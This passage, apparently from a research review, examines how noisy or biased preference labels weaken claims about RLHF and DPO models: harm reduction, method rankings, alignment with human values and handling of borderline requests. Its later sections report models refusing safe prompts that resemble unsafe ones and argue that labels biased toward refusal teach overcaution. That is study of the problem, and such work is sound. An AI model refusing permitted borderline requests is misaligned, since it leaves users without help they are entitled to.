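The claim that preference training makes seriously harmful answers less common is the least vulnerable to unstable labels. When a user asks for bomb-making instructions, nearly all annotators presumably prefer a refusal to a detailed plan. If 95 percent do and 27 percent of labels then flip at random, about 22 similar comparisons are enough to show with 95 percent confidence which response most annotators prefer. If the errors all favor the harmful response, annotators would have to err in almost half of the comparisons to reverse the result.

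The experiments with injected errors support this indirectly, since models still improved with 40 to 45 percent of labels flipped. But those experiments measured overall quality or accuracy, not how often a model gives dangerous answers. Chehbouni and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their three models refused far more unsafe prompts once the training data included the harmlessness pairs, although some of those refusals were only confusion.

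Unstable labels may make the reduction in harmful answers smaller. Random label flips shrink the margin by which safe responses outscore harmful ones, and rare harms may have too few pairs for errors to cancel out. It is therefore much safer to claim that harmful answers became less common than that they became extremely rare.

### Claims that one method beats another

One training method's lead of a few points over another can easily disappear for reasons unrelated to the methods. Cho and colleagues trained the same model three times with the SimPO method, changing only the random seed, and its score on a standard instruction-following test ranged from 30.4 to 33.0 percent. Flipping 20 percent of the training labels lowered that score by 7 points, about twice GAPO's original lead over SimPO.

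The ranking of methods also varies between studies. With 20 percent of labels randomly flipped in HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues found robust DPO one point ahead of Dr.DPO, while Qu and colleagues found robust DPO 16 points behind. Qu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and compared every method with ordinary DPO. When they flipped 40 percent of labels, robust DPO won 41.4 percent of its comparisons and Dr.DPO won 39.9 percent. With 800 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, and Dr.DPO was still slightly ahead if ties count as half.

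Tuning can also determine which method wins. On Reddit summaries with 20 percent of labels flipped, Qu and colleagues' method won 61.6 percent of comparisons with the best value of one threshold and 50.9 percent with another value, while Dr.DPO won 55.4 percent. The choice of judge can change the ranking too. Without added flips, one version of Kim and colleagues' method led DPO by 2.8 points when scored by a reward model but trailed it by 0.5 when scored by GPT-4o mini.

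Yeh and colleagues and Song and colleagues both got better models with cleaner labels. For Song and colleagues, the gain was about half a point of accuracy. A new method that gains half a point on the original labels might therefore lose its lead on repaired ones.

Large and consistent leads are more credible. Wang and colleagues compared UDPO with DPO on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries, and UDPO won by 5 to 21 points in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and flip rate. New labels could change the size of that lead but would probably not reverse it, unless they contained a bias that affected the two methods differently.

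### Claims about human values

A claim that a model matches human values depends on whose labels trained it, and correcting random errors doesn't change that. The robust methods are designed to recover the preferences that a given group of annotators would have expressed without mistakes. For HH-RLHF, that group consists mostly of about 20 workers, so even a perfect correction would produce a model that matches those workers' preferences.

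Kim and colleagues call the true distribution of human preferences "an idealized and inaccessible object" and argue that more data won't remove the uncertainty, because people are subjective and change their minds. That may be too pessimistic about clear cases, and repeated labels from many people can at least measure the disagreement. But the description fits the experiments here. They all had to use a substitute for human values, such as a reward model, a sentiment classifier or existing labels, so their results show how well a method recovers that substitute.

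A model can predict a particular group's choices better than chance, and new labels from the same group would confirm this. The claim that the model reflects what people in general want is harder to defend. It would need new annotators from other groups, and the DICES ratings and the n-word image give reason to expect them to answer differently on some topics.

### Claims about borderline requests

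Unstable labels most weaken claims that a model handles borderline requests correctly. If 60 percent of careful annotators prefer an explanation to a refusal, random flips at 27 percent reduce their majority to 54.6 percent. Showing which response most annotators prefer then takes about 450 similar comparisons instead of 22. A small bias can reverse the result. If annotators wrongly pick the refusal in more than one in six of the cases where the explanation is better, and make no mistakes in the other direction, the model learns to refuse.

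The evidence is consistent with this, though none of it tests borderline requests directly. In Im and Li's experiment, flips did more damage where the two kinds of prompts were harder to tell apart. In the length experiment, biased flips did more damage than the same number of random flips, at every rate and with all three methods. Chehbouni and colleagues' models also refused many safe prompts that merely resembled unsafe ones, but nobody retrained them on new labels to see how much of this the annotators' choices had caused.

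To measure how much unstable labels change a trained model, researchers could collect five or more labels on each of several thousand borderline pairs. They would train one model on the majority choices, a second on those choices with some flipped at random, and a third with the same number flipped toward refusals. Annotators who had labeled none of the training pairs would then judge the models' answers to new borderline requests. If the third model refused far more often than the second, a dataset's overall error rate would be a poor guide to how models trained on it treat such requests, and developers would also need to know whether the errors favor refusals.
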